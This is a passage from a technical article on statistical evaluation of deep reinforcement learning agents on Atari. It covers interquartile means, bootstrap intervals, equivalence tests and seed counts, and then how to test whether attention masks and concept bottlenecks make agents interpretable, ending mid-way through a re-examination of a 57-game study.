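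Noise affects the frame ratio most, because a noisy curve will touch the threshold early by luck. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the return of a typical DQN run had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points across late checkpoints, depending on the version and the task, while the proposed agent's was at most 0.6. Taking the first crossing would favour the noisier agent, as picking the best snapshot does. A safer rule is to smooth each curve and require the score to stay above the threshold at the next checkpoint too.

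### Runs that never reach the threshold

Suppose three runs of the bottleneck agent reach the threshold after 6, 8 and 10 million frames, and two more have not reached it when training stops at 20 million. Leaving out the two unfinished runs gives an average of 8 million frames, which makes an unreliable agent look fast. Counting them as 20 million gives 12.8 million, which is still too low, since both would have needed more than 20 million. The median is 10 million no matter how long the two unfinished runs would have taken.

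If a run doesn't reach the threshold before the experiment ends, its frame count is censored, meaning the researcher knows only that it exceeds the budget. The median over runs can still be computed as long as more than half of the runs succeed. If most of the bottleneck agent's runs fail, the researcher can give only a lower bound on the frame ratio. For example, if the plain agent needs 8 million frames and the budget is 20 million, the ratio is above 20 / 8 = 2.5. If most runs of both agents fail, the game has no usable frame ratio at that threshold, and the researcher should report how many games this affects.

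The share of runs that succeed is also informative, but it is very uncertain when there are few runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference* uses Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions. When all 50 runs succeed, the 95% interval for the chance that a new run will succeed starts at 92.9%. With only five runs, the same formula gives an interval that starts at 57% if all five succeed, and one from 23% to 88% if three succeed.

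The threshold should be applied to each run, not to the average curve. If one run jumps from 0% to 100% after 2 million frames and another does so after 10 million, their average reaches 50% after 2 million frames but 60% only after 10 million. Raising the threshold from 50% to 60% would then add 8 million frames to the measured learning time. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives real examples of average curves that no individual run follows.

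### Averaging frame ratios

Suppose the bottleneck doubles the frames needed on one game and halves them on another. Dividing the bottleneck agent's frames by the plain agent's gives ratios of 2 and 0.5, and their ordinary average is 1.25. Dividing the other way gives 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so each agent appears to need 25% more frames than the other.

Averaging the logarithms removes the contradiction, because doubling and halving then cancel:

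average ratio = exp[(1/M) · Σ ln(R_g)],

where R_g is the frame ratio on game g and M is the number of games. For 2 and 0.5 the result is 1. If some ratios are only bounds, the median ratio across games is usable as long as the bounds leave no doubt about which value is in the middle.

Another approach is to combine the games first and then find the crossing. In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues counted the experience an agent needed before its IQM over 26 games reached human level. Their agent needed a fifth as much as the strongest earlier agent of its kind, and at most a sixteenth as much as DQN or Rainbow. Because this method combines the games, it gives a ratio even when an agent never reaches human level on some of them, but it can't show on which games a bottleneck slows learning.

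### Mean, median and interquartile mean

Scores need an average too, and the choice of average can reverse the conclusion. The eight games below are invented.

| Game | Plain agent (HNS) | Bottleneck agent (HNS) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | −20% |
| 2 | 20% | 16% | −20% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | −17% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | −12% |
| 5 | 140% | 125% | −11% |
| 6 | 250% | 230% | −8% |
| 7 | 600% | 560% | −7% |
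| 8 | 3,000% | 3,600% | +20% |
| Mean | 521.9% | 584.1% | +12% |
| Median | 120.0% | 106.5% | −11% |
| IQM | 137.5% | 123.3% | −10% |

The bottleneck lowers the score on seven of the eight games by a total of 102 points, but the mean rises by 12% because the score on game 8 increases by 600 points. The median (the average of games 4 and 5) and the IQM (the average of games 3 to 6) both fall by about a tenth.

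Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommend the IQM for comparisons with few runs in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They calculate it from individual runs, not from one average per game. With 57 games and five runs each, they pool all 285 scores, drop the top and bottom quarters, and average the rest. The IQM resists outliers better than the mean, and varies less than the median from one set of runs to another because it uses half of the scores.

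Because the IQM drops half of the scores, it can hide large losses caused by a bottleneck. If the bottleneck agent scored zero on games 1 and 2, its IQM would still be 123.3%. The same would be true if its score on game 8 fell from 3,600% to 300%, a tenth of the plain agent's. The IQM could also hide a collapse like DAQN's on BeamRider. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) prefer the mean because anyone who wants an algorithm that works reliably on every problem needs a measure that includes the worst results.

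Averaging the per-game changes on a log scale avoids both problems. It weights every game equally and gives a change of −10% in the example. It works only when both scores are well above zero, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% of human level would count as a doubling. The optimality gap, which Agarwal and colleagues also recommend, works for low scores too. It is the average shortfall from 100% HNS, with scores above 100% counted as no shortfall. In the example, the gap grows from 26.9 to 30.3 points because the bottleneck agent does worse on the four games where it is below human level.

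### Intervals from the stratified bootstrap

An estimate of a bottleneck's cost needs an uncertainty interval, because two groups of runs can differ by chance alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs of one agent on a simulated running task, all with identical settings, into two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016).

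Agarwal and colleagues recommend the stratified bootstrap, which uses the runs at hand to imitate repeating the experiment. For a comparison of two agents with N runs each per game, it works as follows:

1. For each game, draw N runs at random from the plain agent's N runs. The same run may come up more than once. Do the same for the bottleneck agent.
2. Calculate the IQM of each agent from the drawn runs and subtract one from the other.
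3. Repeat this many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions for averages such as the IQM.
4. Sort the differences. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

"Stratified" means the draws stay within each game, so every repetition includes all the games equally often. If the researcher draws whole learning curves, the same repetitions also give intervals for the area cost and the frame ratio. The interval has to be for the difference between the agents, because the agents' separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero.

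Bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few runs. For an average of scores over N runs, the spread of the bootstrap results is too small by a factor of √((N − 1)/N), which makes the interval 18% too narrow with three runs and 5% too narrow with ten. Agarwal and colleagues checked the intervals against 200 runs of a single agent. For averages over 26 games, the percentile intervals were too narrow with three runs per game but reliable from about ten. For the mean score on a single game, reliable intervals took at least 20 to 30 runs, and on many games even 30 were not enough. A claim that a bottleneck hurts on one game therefore needs more runs per game than a claim about the average.

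These intervals describe what would happen with new runs on the same games. Agarwal and colleagues also drew the games at random to estimate what would happen on different games, which made the intervals much wider.

Using the same random seeds for both agents reduces the noise only if seeds that give one agent high scores tend to do the same for the other. *Temporal-Causal Inference* uses 50 shared seeds, subtracts the scores seed by seed and bootstraps the differences. On Atari, Agarwal and colleagues trained the same agent twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because graphics cards do not perform every calculation in a fixed order. The scores of two agents with different encoders would probably be even less correlated.

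### A hundred runs of the same agents

Agarwal and colleagues tested how much published comparisons depend on luck by training each of five agents, all built on Rainbow, 100 times on each of the 26 Atari 100k games. Earlier studies had mostly used three or five runs. Including additional runs for checks, the project took 18,200 runs, or between 2,400 and 3,600 days of computing on one graphics card.

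Some published medians were far too high and others far too low. Among the agents tested, DER was probably better than OTR, although OTR's published score was higher. SPR's median score was on average 3 points higher with five runs than with 100, a bias more than a third as large as its 8-point average lead over DrQ. The IQM had almost no such bias. For SPR, it shifted by 0.6 points between three runs and 100, while the median shifted by 5.

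With five runs, the 95% interval for SPR's lead over the original version of DrQ ran from −9 to 18 points. The interval for the lead over DER of DrQ with standard exploration settings ran from 1 to 21 points. Both intervals include trivial and large differences.

### Performance profiles and the probability of improvement

An average hides which scores changed. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also plot a performance profile, which gives the share of all runs that score above each level τ:

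F(τ) = (number of runs with HNS above τ) / (M · N).

In the eight-game example, 75% of the plain agent's scores and 62.5% of the bottleneck agent's are above 55% HNS. Above 3,200%, the figures are 0% and 12.5%. The plain agent's curve is at or above the bottleneck agent's over most of the range, and the curves cross only at the far right, where game 8 lies. If the bottleneck agent had scored zero on games 1 and 2, the profile would change but the IQM would not.

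A profile still pools scores across games. If a bottleneck raised one game's score from 50% to 200% and lowered another's from 200% to 50%, the profile, mean, median and IQM would all stay the same. Only a game-by-game list of the differences would show these changes.

The probability of improvement does compare the agents within each game. For game g, the researcher pairs every run of the bottleneck agent with every run of the plain agent and counts how often the bottleneck agent scores higher, with ties counting as half. The result is then averaged over the games:

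P(bottleneck better) = (1/M) · Σ_g (wins + ½ · ties) / N².

If the plain agent scores 50, 60 and 70 on a game and the bottleneck agent scores 40, 55 and 65, the bottleneck agent wins three of the nine pairs, or 33%. A value of 50% means neither agent tends to win. Agarwal and colleagues applied this measure to published claims of progress on Procgen, another set of games. Several of the claimed improvements had a probability of only 50% to 70%, and one had a probability of 40% to 50%.

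Probability of improvement doesn't measure the size of a difference, so it can't serve as the cost. If scores barely vary between runs, a bottleneck that lowers every score by 1% has a probability of improvement near 0%. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20% of the average, a bottleneck that lowers the average score by 5% has a probability of improvement of 43%.

### Later criticism and current practice

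Many researchers use these methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), a study of Atari agents, reports the IQM with 95% stratified bootstrap intervals. *Stackelberg Coupling* uses the IQM within each task and bootstraps the difference between agents.

Jordan and colleagues doubt that the intervals can be trusted with so few runs. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic tasks, enough to estimate the true averages almost exactly. They then drew small samples from these runs and checked how often the bootstrap intervals missed the true averages. When every task had equal weight, the intervals became reliable only at roughly 50 to 100 runs per algorithm and task, whereas Agarwal and colleagues had found about ten to be enough.

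Of the two studies, only that of Jordan and colleagues required the intervals of all eight algorithms to be right at the same time. To correct for this, they divided the permitted error by 112, the number of combinations of algorithm and task. Each interval then depends on the most extreme bootstrap results, which are hard to estimate from a small sample. Comparing one bottleneck agent with one plain agent does not need this correction, so ten runs may be enough for the average over many games. However, the two studies also used different tasks and normalized scores differently, and nobody has repeated the test of Jordan and colleagues on Atari. Jordan and colleagues also found that adding tasks reduces the uncertainty, and that it takes many runs to tell algorithms apart when their scores are similar, which is usually the case with a bottleneck.

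*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that a DQN agent on one small navigation task needed about 20 runs for accurate bootstrap intervals. In *CRAX* (2026), a test suite for safe reinforcement learning, the margin of error was about 90% of the average score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to have similar scores. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore weak evidence that an agent is consistent.

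*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that a confidence interval doesn't describe how much individual runs differ. The interval shrinks as runs accumulate, but the spread between runs stays the same. In one simulated task, 30% of the runs of an ordinary PPO agent failed, and they fell outside the usual band of one standard deviation around the average. The paper recommends plotting every run and highlighting those at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. For a bottleneck, such a plot could show that a mask leaves most runs unharmed but makes one in five fail completely, a pattern the average would blur.

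### Why "no significant difference" does not mean free

Suppose a plain agent averages 100 points and a bottleneck agent 90, each over five runs with a standard deviation of 15. The 95% interval for the cost runs from −12 to 32 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes a loss of almost a third of the plain agent's score. If the true cost were 10 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about 15% of the time.

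Agarwal and colleagues found that SPR's lead over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs per game but was significant with more runs. A report of "no improvement" from the smaller experiment would therefore have been wrong. Likewise, a small experiment can make almost any bottleneck appear to have no effect on learning efficiency.

To support a claim that a bottleneck is free, or nearly so, the researcher has to turn the question round. Before training, they set a margin, the largest cost they would accept in exchange for readability. An equivalence test then asks whether the data rule out a cost beyond that margin. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for a loss larger than the margin and one for an equally large gain. Passing both is the same as having a 90% interval that lies entirely inside the margin. With a margin of 5% of the plain agent's score,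 the possible results look like this:

| 90% interval for the cost | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 7% to 15% | The cost is larger than the margin |
| 1% to 4% | There is a cost, but it is within the margin |
| −2% to 3% | No cost detected, and any cost is within the margin |
| −3% to 12% | The experiment cannot decide |

An ordinary significance test would give "no significant difference" for both of the last two rows. A researcher who doesn't mind an unexpected gain can check only the upper end of the interval.

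The margin depends on what the agent is for, and losing 5% of the score is not equivalent to needing 5% more frames. Researchers must set the margin before they see the results, because anyone who has seen an interval ending at 7% will be tempted to call 8% acceptable. An average can also hide a large loss on a single game. If a bottleneck removed 90% of the score on one game out of 57 and did not affect the rest, the average loss would be only 1.6%. A margin on the average therefore needs a second rule that limits the loss on each game, for example to a quarter of its score.

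### How many seeds a 5% cost needs

The number of runs needed to detect the cost depends on the size of the cost, the noise between runs and the number of games. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, brought power analysis, the method for calculating this number, to deep reinforcement learning. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends starting with a pilot of about ten seeds to measure the noise, then choosing the smallest difference that would matter.

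Let c be the standard deviation between runs as a share of the average score, m the cost to detect and M the number of games. For an 80% chance of detecting the cost with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each agent needs about

N = 15.7 · c² / (M · m²)

runs per game. The constant is 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)², where the 2 is there because both agents are noisy. The formula assumes equal noise in both agents and on every game, and it applies to the average of the per-game percentage losses.

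We can roughly estimate c from the 100 runs of DQN and Rainbow in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Over the last 500,000 steps of training on five Atari games, Rainbow averaged 71.2 on a normalized scale with a typical standard deviation of 6.6, and DQN averaged 21.0 with a typical standard deviation of 7.8, so c is about 9% for Rainbow and 37% for DQN. The table gives the number of runs per game needed to detect a 5% cost with each agent.

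| Noise between runs (c) | 1 game | 10 games | 26 games | 57 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 393 | 40 | 16 | 7 |
| 40% | 1,005 | 101 | 39 | 18 |

Three runs on one game can't detect a 5% cost at any of these noise levels. Across 57 games, seven runs per game are enough when the noise is 25%. For two agents that is 798 runs, or about 250 days on one graphics card at Schmidt and Schmied's speed of 7.5 hours per run. The entries of two and three runs per game are too optimistic, because so few runs are not enough to measure the noise or compute a bootstrap. Ten runs per game is a more sensible minimum.

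Showing that a bottleneck causes no loss in learning efficiency takes a similar number of runs if there really is none. With a 5% margin, the two-sided equivalence test needs 9% more runs than the table gives, and the one-sided check for a loss needs 21% fewer. But if the true loss is 2%, it is only 3 percentage points below the margin, and the number of runs grows by a factor of (5/3)², or 2.8. With noise of 25% and 57 games, the one-sided check then needs 16 runs per game instead of 6.

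Measuring the area cost may take fewer runs than measuring the cost in final score. In the same experiment, averaging over all 50 million steps reduces the noise to about 8% for Rainbow and 24% for DQN. If the percentage cost were the same on both measures, this would save about 30% of the runs for Rainbow and 60% for DQN.

For the IQM or the median, a simulation is more reliable than the formula. The researcher takes a large set of runs of one agent, such as those Agarwal and colleagues published, and makes a copy with every score lowered by 5%. Repeatedly drawing N runs per game from each version shows how often the interval for the difference excludes zero at that N. Agarwal and colleagues ran a similar simulation with SPR, but raised the scores in one copy. With medians, they needed 25 runs per game to detect a difference of 25% and 100 runs to detect one of 10%. Halving the difference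 roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, so detecting a 5% difference would take about 400 runs per game. The IQM needed far fewer runs than the median.

Running more seeds cannot determine how much a bottleneck would reduce learning efficiency on untested games. If the true reduction varies between games with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average over 57 games has a margin of error of about 6.5 points even with unlimited runs. DAQN's losses varied by more than that across its six games. A claim that a bottleneck reduces learning efficiency by less than 5% may therefore be true for the 57 Atari games but unproven for any others.

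## Checking what the bottleneck gained in interpretability

Whether a 5% loss in learning efficiency is acceptable depends on how much interpretability the bottleneck adds. That gain has to be measured separately, because a mask or a list of objects isn't automatically informative. A display is clear if people can tell what it shows, faithful if it shows what drives the agent's actions, and useful if it helps people predict or correct the agent. A display can have one of these properties without another. A crisp outline around the ball is clear, but it isn't faithful if the policy ignores the ball. A faithful map that covers half the screen may not help anyone predict or correct the agent.

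### Clarity, and where people look

Researchers can test clarity directly by showing people frames with the mask laid over the game and asking which object it highlights most. The correct answer is the object with the largest total mask weight inside its outline. With five objects on the screen, guessing would be right 20% of the time. For a concept bottleneck, people can read an entry such as "ball, height 40" and point to the object on the screen.

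An easier substitute is to compare the mask with where people look while they play. Nikulin and colleagues describe the Atari-HEAD dataset as 44 hours of human play on 16 games, with recorded eye movements. They used three measures to compare their agents' masks with the players' fixations, the points where the gaze rested.

Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the fixations:

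NSS = (1/F) · Σ (s(p) − mean) / standard deviation,

where s(p) is the map's brightness at fixation p and F is the number of fixations. Zero means that people looked at places of average brightness. On a map of 100 cells with a single bright one, a fixation on the bright cell counts 9.95 and any other counts −0.10, so NSS strongly rewards a sharp map that is right.

KL divergence treats the map s and the blurred fixations f as probability distributions and measures how far apart they are:

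KL = Σ f(p) · log(f(p) / s(p)),

where the sum runs over all pixels. Identical maps score 0, and higher values are worse. With the blur that Nikulin and colleagues used, a uniform map would score about 4.4 at most.

Shuffled AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the map is brighter at a fixation from the current frame than at a fixation from another frame of the same game. Chance is 0.5. If people usually look near the middle of the screen, a map that always highlights the middle can have a high NSS, but its shuffled AUC will be close to 0.5.

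In the table, the first number is the NSS and the second is the shuffled AUC. BeamRider is missing because it is not in Atari-HEAD.

| Game | DAQN | Region-Sensitive module | FLS | FLS, summed | Dense FLS, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.34 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.75 / 0.61 | 1.39 / 0.70 |
| Enduro | 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.92 / 0.55 | 1.59 / 0.53 | 0.25 / 0.54 | 0.63 / 0.58 |
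| MsPacman | 0.88 / 0.60 | 0.94 / 0.63 | 0.63 / 0.52 | 0.62 / 0.52 | −0.14 / 0.61 |
| Seaquest | 0.33 / 0.50 | 0.96 / 0.63 | 0.56 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.49 | 0.80 / 0.69 |
| SpaceInvaders | 1.90 / 0.68 | 1.78 / 0.68 | 1.66 / 0.66 | 1.57 / 0.66 | −0.23 / 0.42 |

Nikulin and colleagues rightly conclude that no model was a clear winner, but their conclusion that every model did better than random has exceptions. FLS was below chance on Seaquest, with a shuffled AUC of 0.45, and Dense FLS was below chance on SpaceInvaders by both measures. By KL divergence, DAQN on Seaquest (4.42) and the summed FLS on Enduro (4.75) were no better than a uniform map.

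The measures also gave conflicting results on Enduro, a driving game, where FLS had the highest NSS of all the models but a shuffled AUC close to chance. This may be because players look at roughly the same stretch of road throughout, so a map that hardly changes can match their gaze well. A researcher who reported only NSS would give FLS credit for following the player's gaze from moment to moment.

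### Why matching human gaze is not faithfulness

In *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026), Maier, Bayer and Krauss object that Nikulin and colleagues' test relies on eye-tracking, a "behavioural surrogate" that records what people do rather than what the agent computes. For example, a network could learn to predict human gaze in a side branch that has no connection to the policy. The maps from that branch would match the eye-tracking data almost perfectly but reveal nothing about the agent's actions.

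A faithful attention map can also match human gaze poorly. If an agent relies on something people ignore, an accurate map will differ from their gaze, and an inspector needs to see that difference. Choosing the design with the most human-like maps could therefore mean rejecting designs whose maps reveal faults.

A higher gaze score may also just reflect that the agent has learned more. *Attention Trajectories* cites a 2021 study by Guo and colleagues in which the attention of PPO agents became more like human gaze as their performance improved during training. Gaze comparisons should therefore use agents that play equally well. Gaze similarity is still some evidence that a display will look sensible to people, but it can't replace a test of what drives the agent's actions.

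### Changing what the display shows

Faithfulness requires an experiment in which the researcher changes something and sees whether the action follows:

1. Collect several hundred frames from the agent's own play.
2. In each frame, change an object that the display marks as important, for example by moving the ball.
3. In a second copy of the frame, make a change of similar size to something the display marks as unimportant.
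4. Compare how much the two changes affect the agent's choice of action.

For a policy π that outputs probabilities, the size of the effect is

change = ½ · Σ |π(a | original) − π(a | edited)|,

where the sum runs over the actions a. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the agent switches entirely to other actions. If the probabilities of left, right and stay go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the change is 0.5. For an agent that outputs values instead, the researcher can count how often its preferred action changes. Moving an object is better than erasing it, because a screen with no ball may be unlike anything the agent met in training. For a mask, the edit should cover the pixels that feed the weight, since an enlarged mask may be drawn in the wrong place.

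*Attention Trajectories* applies this approach to ordinary agents in Breakout, adding up the saliency over each type of object. By the end of training, DQN and a related agent, QR-DQN, gave about 60% of their attention to the bricks, while PPO and another actor-critic agent gave about 20%. When the bricks changed colour, DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward, while the two actor-critic agents lost almost none. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall, which received little attention, had no measurable effect on any agent. The saliency maps had therefore correctly shown which agents depended on the bricks.

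Such checks are rare. The same paper cites a 2020 review by Atrey and colleagues, who found that researchers had verified only 7% of interpretability claims by experiment.

With a built-in mask, the researcher can also change the weights directly. A weight of exactly zero means that the features at that location can't reach the policy through the mask. A high weight shows only that the policy could have used the features, because later layers may ignore them, so the researcher has to intervene to find out whether it did.

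### Information the display does not reveal

Masks, like concept units, can leak information, and information can also bypass the bottleneck and reach the policy. Leakage makes a display less faithful. It can also make the bottleneck seem to reduce learning efficiency only slightly, because the agent still has unrestricted access to the screen.

Information can most simply pass through an attention mask unnoticed by way of a small weight that later layers amplify. Mott and colleagues tested for this by setting low weights to zero. The mask also shows only one number per location but lets through many features, such as 64. A viewer can see that the agent is attending to a spot near the ball, but not whether those features encode the ball's speed, its colour or part of a nearby paddle. When the encoder's windows overlap widely, a highlighted location can also carry information about objects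 some distance away. An agent with an LSTM may act on something that the mask highlighted a second ago.

A concept unit can carry unrelated information in its decimals. For example, if a learned encoder outputs the ball's height as a standard 32-bit floating-point number, there are 65,536 possible values from 128 up to 129, and the display may show all of them as 128. The encoder could use the differences between them to encode an enemy's position. Rounding each height to a whole pixel before it reaches the policy prevents this, and objects on the Atari screen sit on whole pixels anyway. If the score falls after rounding, the policy was probably relying on the decimals. Replacing predicted concepts with true ones, as Grupen did, tests for the same problem. SCoBots that get their objects from the console's memory avoid it because fixed functions calculate their concepts.

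Some designs deliberately let information bypass the named concepts. The multi-agent system of Zabounidis and colleagues can include a "residual" layer, which passes unnamed information to the part of the network that picks the action. Delfosse and colleagues left such a layer out of SCoBots so that people could understand the whole input to the decision. An agent with a residual layer may learn faster, but its concepts no longer fully explain its actions.

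A general test for leaks is to keep the displayed values fixed while changing the rest of the screen. If the action changes, information has leaked through the bottleneck. The researcher can also train a small separate network to predict an undisplayed fact, such as the enemy's position, from the bottleneck's output. If the network succeeds, the output contains that information, but the policy may not use it.

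### The Pong agents that followed the wrong paddle

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues computed importance maps for ordinary PPO and DQN agents that played the game well. The maps highlighted the ball, the agent's own paddle and the enemy's paddle, so the agents appeared to be following a sensible strategy of tracking the ball and aiming it past the opponent.

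In the position Delfosse and colleagues examined, the decision tree from an unguided SCoBot chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the enemy's paddle to follow the ball's height after a short delay. The researchers recorded both heights every ten frames while a random agent played for 100,000 frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the enemy's paddle may indicate the ball's height more reliably than the ball itself.

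To test this explanation, they made the enemy invisible but left it in play. The ball behaved as before, so an agent that tracked it should still have been able to return it. Instead, both the deep agents and the unguided SCoBots fell to the level of random play, so the concept bottleneck had exposed the fault without preventing it.

Hiding the enemy also creates a screen that the agents had never seen, and that alone might confuse them. A second version of the game avoids this problem by keeping the enemy visible but stopping it from moving after it returns the ball. Delfosse and colleagues cite results from both versions as reasons to doubt the importance maps.

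The maps correctly highlighted the enemy, but they failed because they showed where the agent was sensitive and not how it used what it saw. People supplied a plausible explanation themselves, whereas the tree showed which relation the agent used to choose its move.

To correct this, Delfosse and colleagues removed the enemy from the list of objects and trained new agents. These agents could play both the ordinary game and the version with the invisible enemy, and they scored about as well in the ordinary game as the unguided SCoBots. A researcher could make the same correction to a pixel-based agent by painting over the enemy's paddle during training, but would first have to know that the paddle was the problem.

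### Whether people can predict or correct the agent

Testing whether the bottleneck's display is useful requires a task with a right answer. In a prediction test, people watch a video of the agent playing and, when it stops, say what the agent will do next. One group sees only the game, a second also sees the bottleneck's display, and a third sees the game with a display taken from another moment of play. The third group is necessary because any display may make people more attentive or more confident. The stopping points should be chosen so that each action comes next equally often. Otherwise, if the agent moves left 60% of the time, someone who always answers "left" will score 60%.

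In a correction test, the researcher plants a fault in some of the agents, such as relying on the enemy's paddle, and asks people which agents are faulty and what to remove. The researcher then retrains the agents with those changes and tests them in a game where the fault matters. Greydanus and colleagues' student study of agents that relied on hint pixels resembles the first half of this test, but its sample was small, so the estimate that 58.1% chose correctly with the maps has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

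The game's own score may not show whether a correction worked. In Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb to the top floor to rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues found that deep agents and unguided SCoBots earned fairly high scores without completing the level, while guided SCoBots completed it. The researchers had corrected the behaviour by adding a reward, so they measured success by how often the agent reached the top.

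### Measures without human judges

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* proposes two automatic proxies for simulatability, which is how easily a person could work through a policy by hand. The time the policy takes to choose an action represents the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes represents the effort of reading all of it. The two can differ widely. A full decision tree with ten levels of yes-or-no tests contains 1,023 tests, but each decision uses only ten.

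The method first "unfolds" each policy into a plain Python program that writes out every operation in sequence, whereas an ordinary program might hide all the arithmetic in a single call to a prediction function. For MountainCar, a task with two inputs and three actions, the unfolded linear policy writes out three weighted sums and picks the largest. Without unfolding, policies of the same type had almost the same measured values even when they had very different numbers of parameters, which contradicts studies in which people found large trees harder to read than small ones.

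The paper applied the measures to about 40,000 policies distilled from trained neural networks, but only about 400 of these policies played Atari games. It reports that its conclusions are similar to those of user studies, and that a more interpretable policy sometimes earns more reward.

The Atari policies started from lists of objects, so the measures assess the step from concepts to action but not the step from pixels to concepts, which a bottleneck on screen input also involves. The measures also don't account for what features mean, so a tree that tests unnamed features gets nearly the same result as an equally large tree that tests ball height and paddle height. Adding an attention mask would hardly change the result, because the convolutional network around it has over a million parameters with or without the mask. The measures are best suited to comparing policies that use the same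 named inputs.

### A game console with known wiring

An intervention shows that an explanation is wrong in a particular case, but nobody has a complete account of a trained network to check explanations against. The mechanism of the Atari 2600 console is fully known, so a researcher can use it to check whether an explanation method identifies the right cause. Maier and colleagues rewrote the console as two programs that let gradients flow from the screen back to the joystick, the memory and the game's code. Both programs matched the memory and every pixel of a standard emulator on all 64 games tested.

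Maier and colleagues demonstrate their method on Space Invaders, where the joystick moves a cannon. The ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero, because the cannon's position is a whole number and doesn't change under tiny adjustments. A saliency method based on this gradient would wrongly show that the joystick has no effect. After they replaced the position step with a smooth approximation, the entire gradient for moving right fell on the cannon. Working backwards, the method gave +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down, which is the correct mapping.

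This explains the console rather than an agent. Maier and colleagues say that they have not studied a learned policy or ranked explanation methods, and that the system is not yet a benchmark. It could expose explanation methods that fail even on a known mechanism, but a method that passes might still fail on a neural network. For now, a researcher with a bottleneck agent has to rely on interventions.

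### Plotting cost against gain

The scores and gaze results from Nikulin and colleagues are enough for a rough first plot. The table compares each agent's scores with the standard network's on the five games with gaze data and averages the changes on a log scale.

| Agent | Average change in score | Average shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FLS | +36% | 0.54 |
| Region-Sensitive module | −14% | 0.63 |
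| DAQN | −32% | 0.61 |
| Dense FLS, summed | −33% | 0.60 |
| FLS, summed | −36% | 0.56 |

DAQN and the two summed agents are poor choices on these figures, because the Region-Sensitive agent did better on both score and agreement with gaze. Choosing between FLS and the Region-Sensitive agent means trading one measure against the other. These comparisons depend on which games are included. Adding BeamRider, where the Region-Sensitive agent collapsed, lowers its average from −14% to −42%. About half of the gain for FLS comes from SpaceInvaders, where scores were extremely noisy.

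These agents differ in much more than the strength of their bottlenecks. A better plot varies the strength within one design. For a mask with weights αᵢ over n locations, the researcher can multiply the features at each location by

wᵢ = (1 − s) + s · n · αᵢ.

At mask strength s = 0 the mask has no effect, and at s = 1 it applies in full. The average weight is always 1, so changing s doesn't change the overall scale of the features. For a concept bottleneck, the researcher could instead vary the number of units in a residual layer, with zero units giving the strictest version.

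The plain agent's gain should not count as zero understanding, because people can already have a post-hoc map of it at no cost to its training. The gain is how much better people do with the bottleneck than with the best such map. Here is an invented example that uses the prediction test:

| Strength s | Correct predictions | Gain over the post-hoc map | Cost in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (post-hoc map) | 50% | 0 points | 0% |
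| 0.5 | 51% | 1 point | 1% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 10 points | 3% |
| 1 | 62% | 12 points | 9% |

The plot shows the gain in interpretability on the horizontal axis and the loss in score on the vertical axis, with one point for each strength. Raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 9 points of accuracy and loses 2% of the score, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 adds 2 points and loses another 6%. Someone willing to lose up to 5% would choose 0.8. But at that strength, a location with a mask weight of zero still passes on 20% of its features, so the mask may look clear even though information from masked locations gets through. Faithfulness therefore needs a separate plot from the same agents.

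Each point on the plot needs uncertainty intervals on both axes. The interval for the gain must account for variation between people and between training runs, because thirty people watching the same trained agent provide evidence about only that agent.

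## The 57-game test of human-understandable encodings, re-examined

Pham and Cangelosi trained four versions of a Rainbow variant for 50 million frames on each of 57 Atari games. The versions were a baseline without a mask, a "CNN with attention" that has overlapping convolutions, the HUE alone, and the full IFE. The published results are two averages of each version's human-normalized scores.

| Version | Column headed "Median" | Column headed "Mean" |
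|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 922.43% | 139.75% |
| CNN with attention | 955.48% | 145.99% |
| HUE alone | 896.16% | 133.52% |
| Full IFE | 944.36% | 157.21% |

When they present these results, Pham and Cangelosi call the IFE's performance "comparable" to a traditional convolutional network's and the HUE's worse. In their conclusion, they make the stronger claim that they have demonstrated the IFE's superiority in data efficiency.

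### Which average is which

The "Mean" and "Median" headings are probably swapped. A few Atari games produce scores of several thousand percent, which pull the mean far above the median, but the column headed "Median" has the larger numbers. Schmidt and Schmied, who developed the baseline agent, reported a mean of 1,174.2% and a median of 205.7% on 53 games after 10 million frames. Their mean is 5.7 times their median, which is similar to the ratio in Pham and Cangelosi's baseline, where the larger number is 6.6 times the smaller one.

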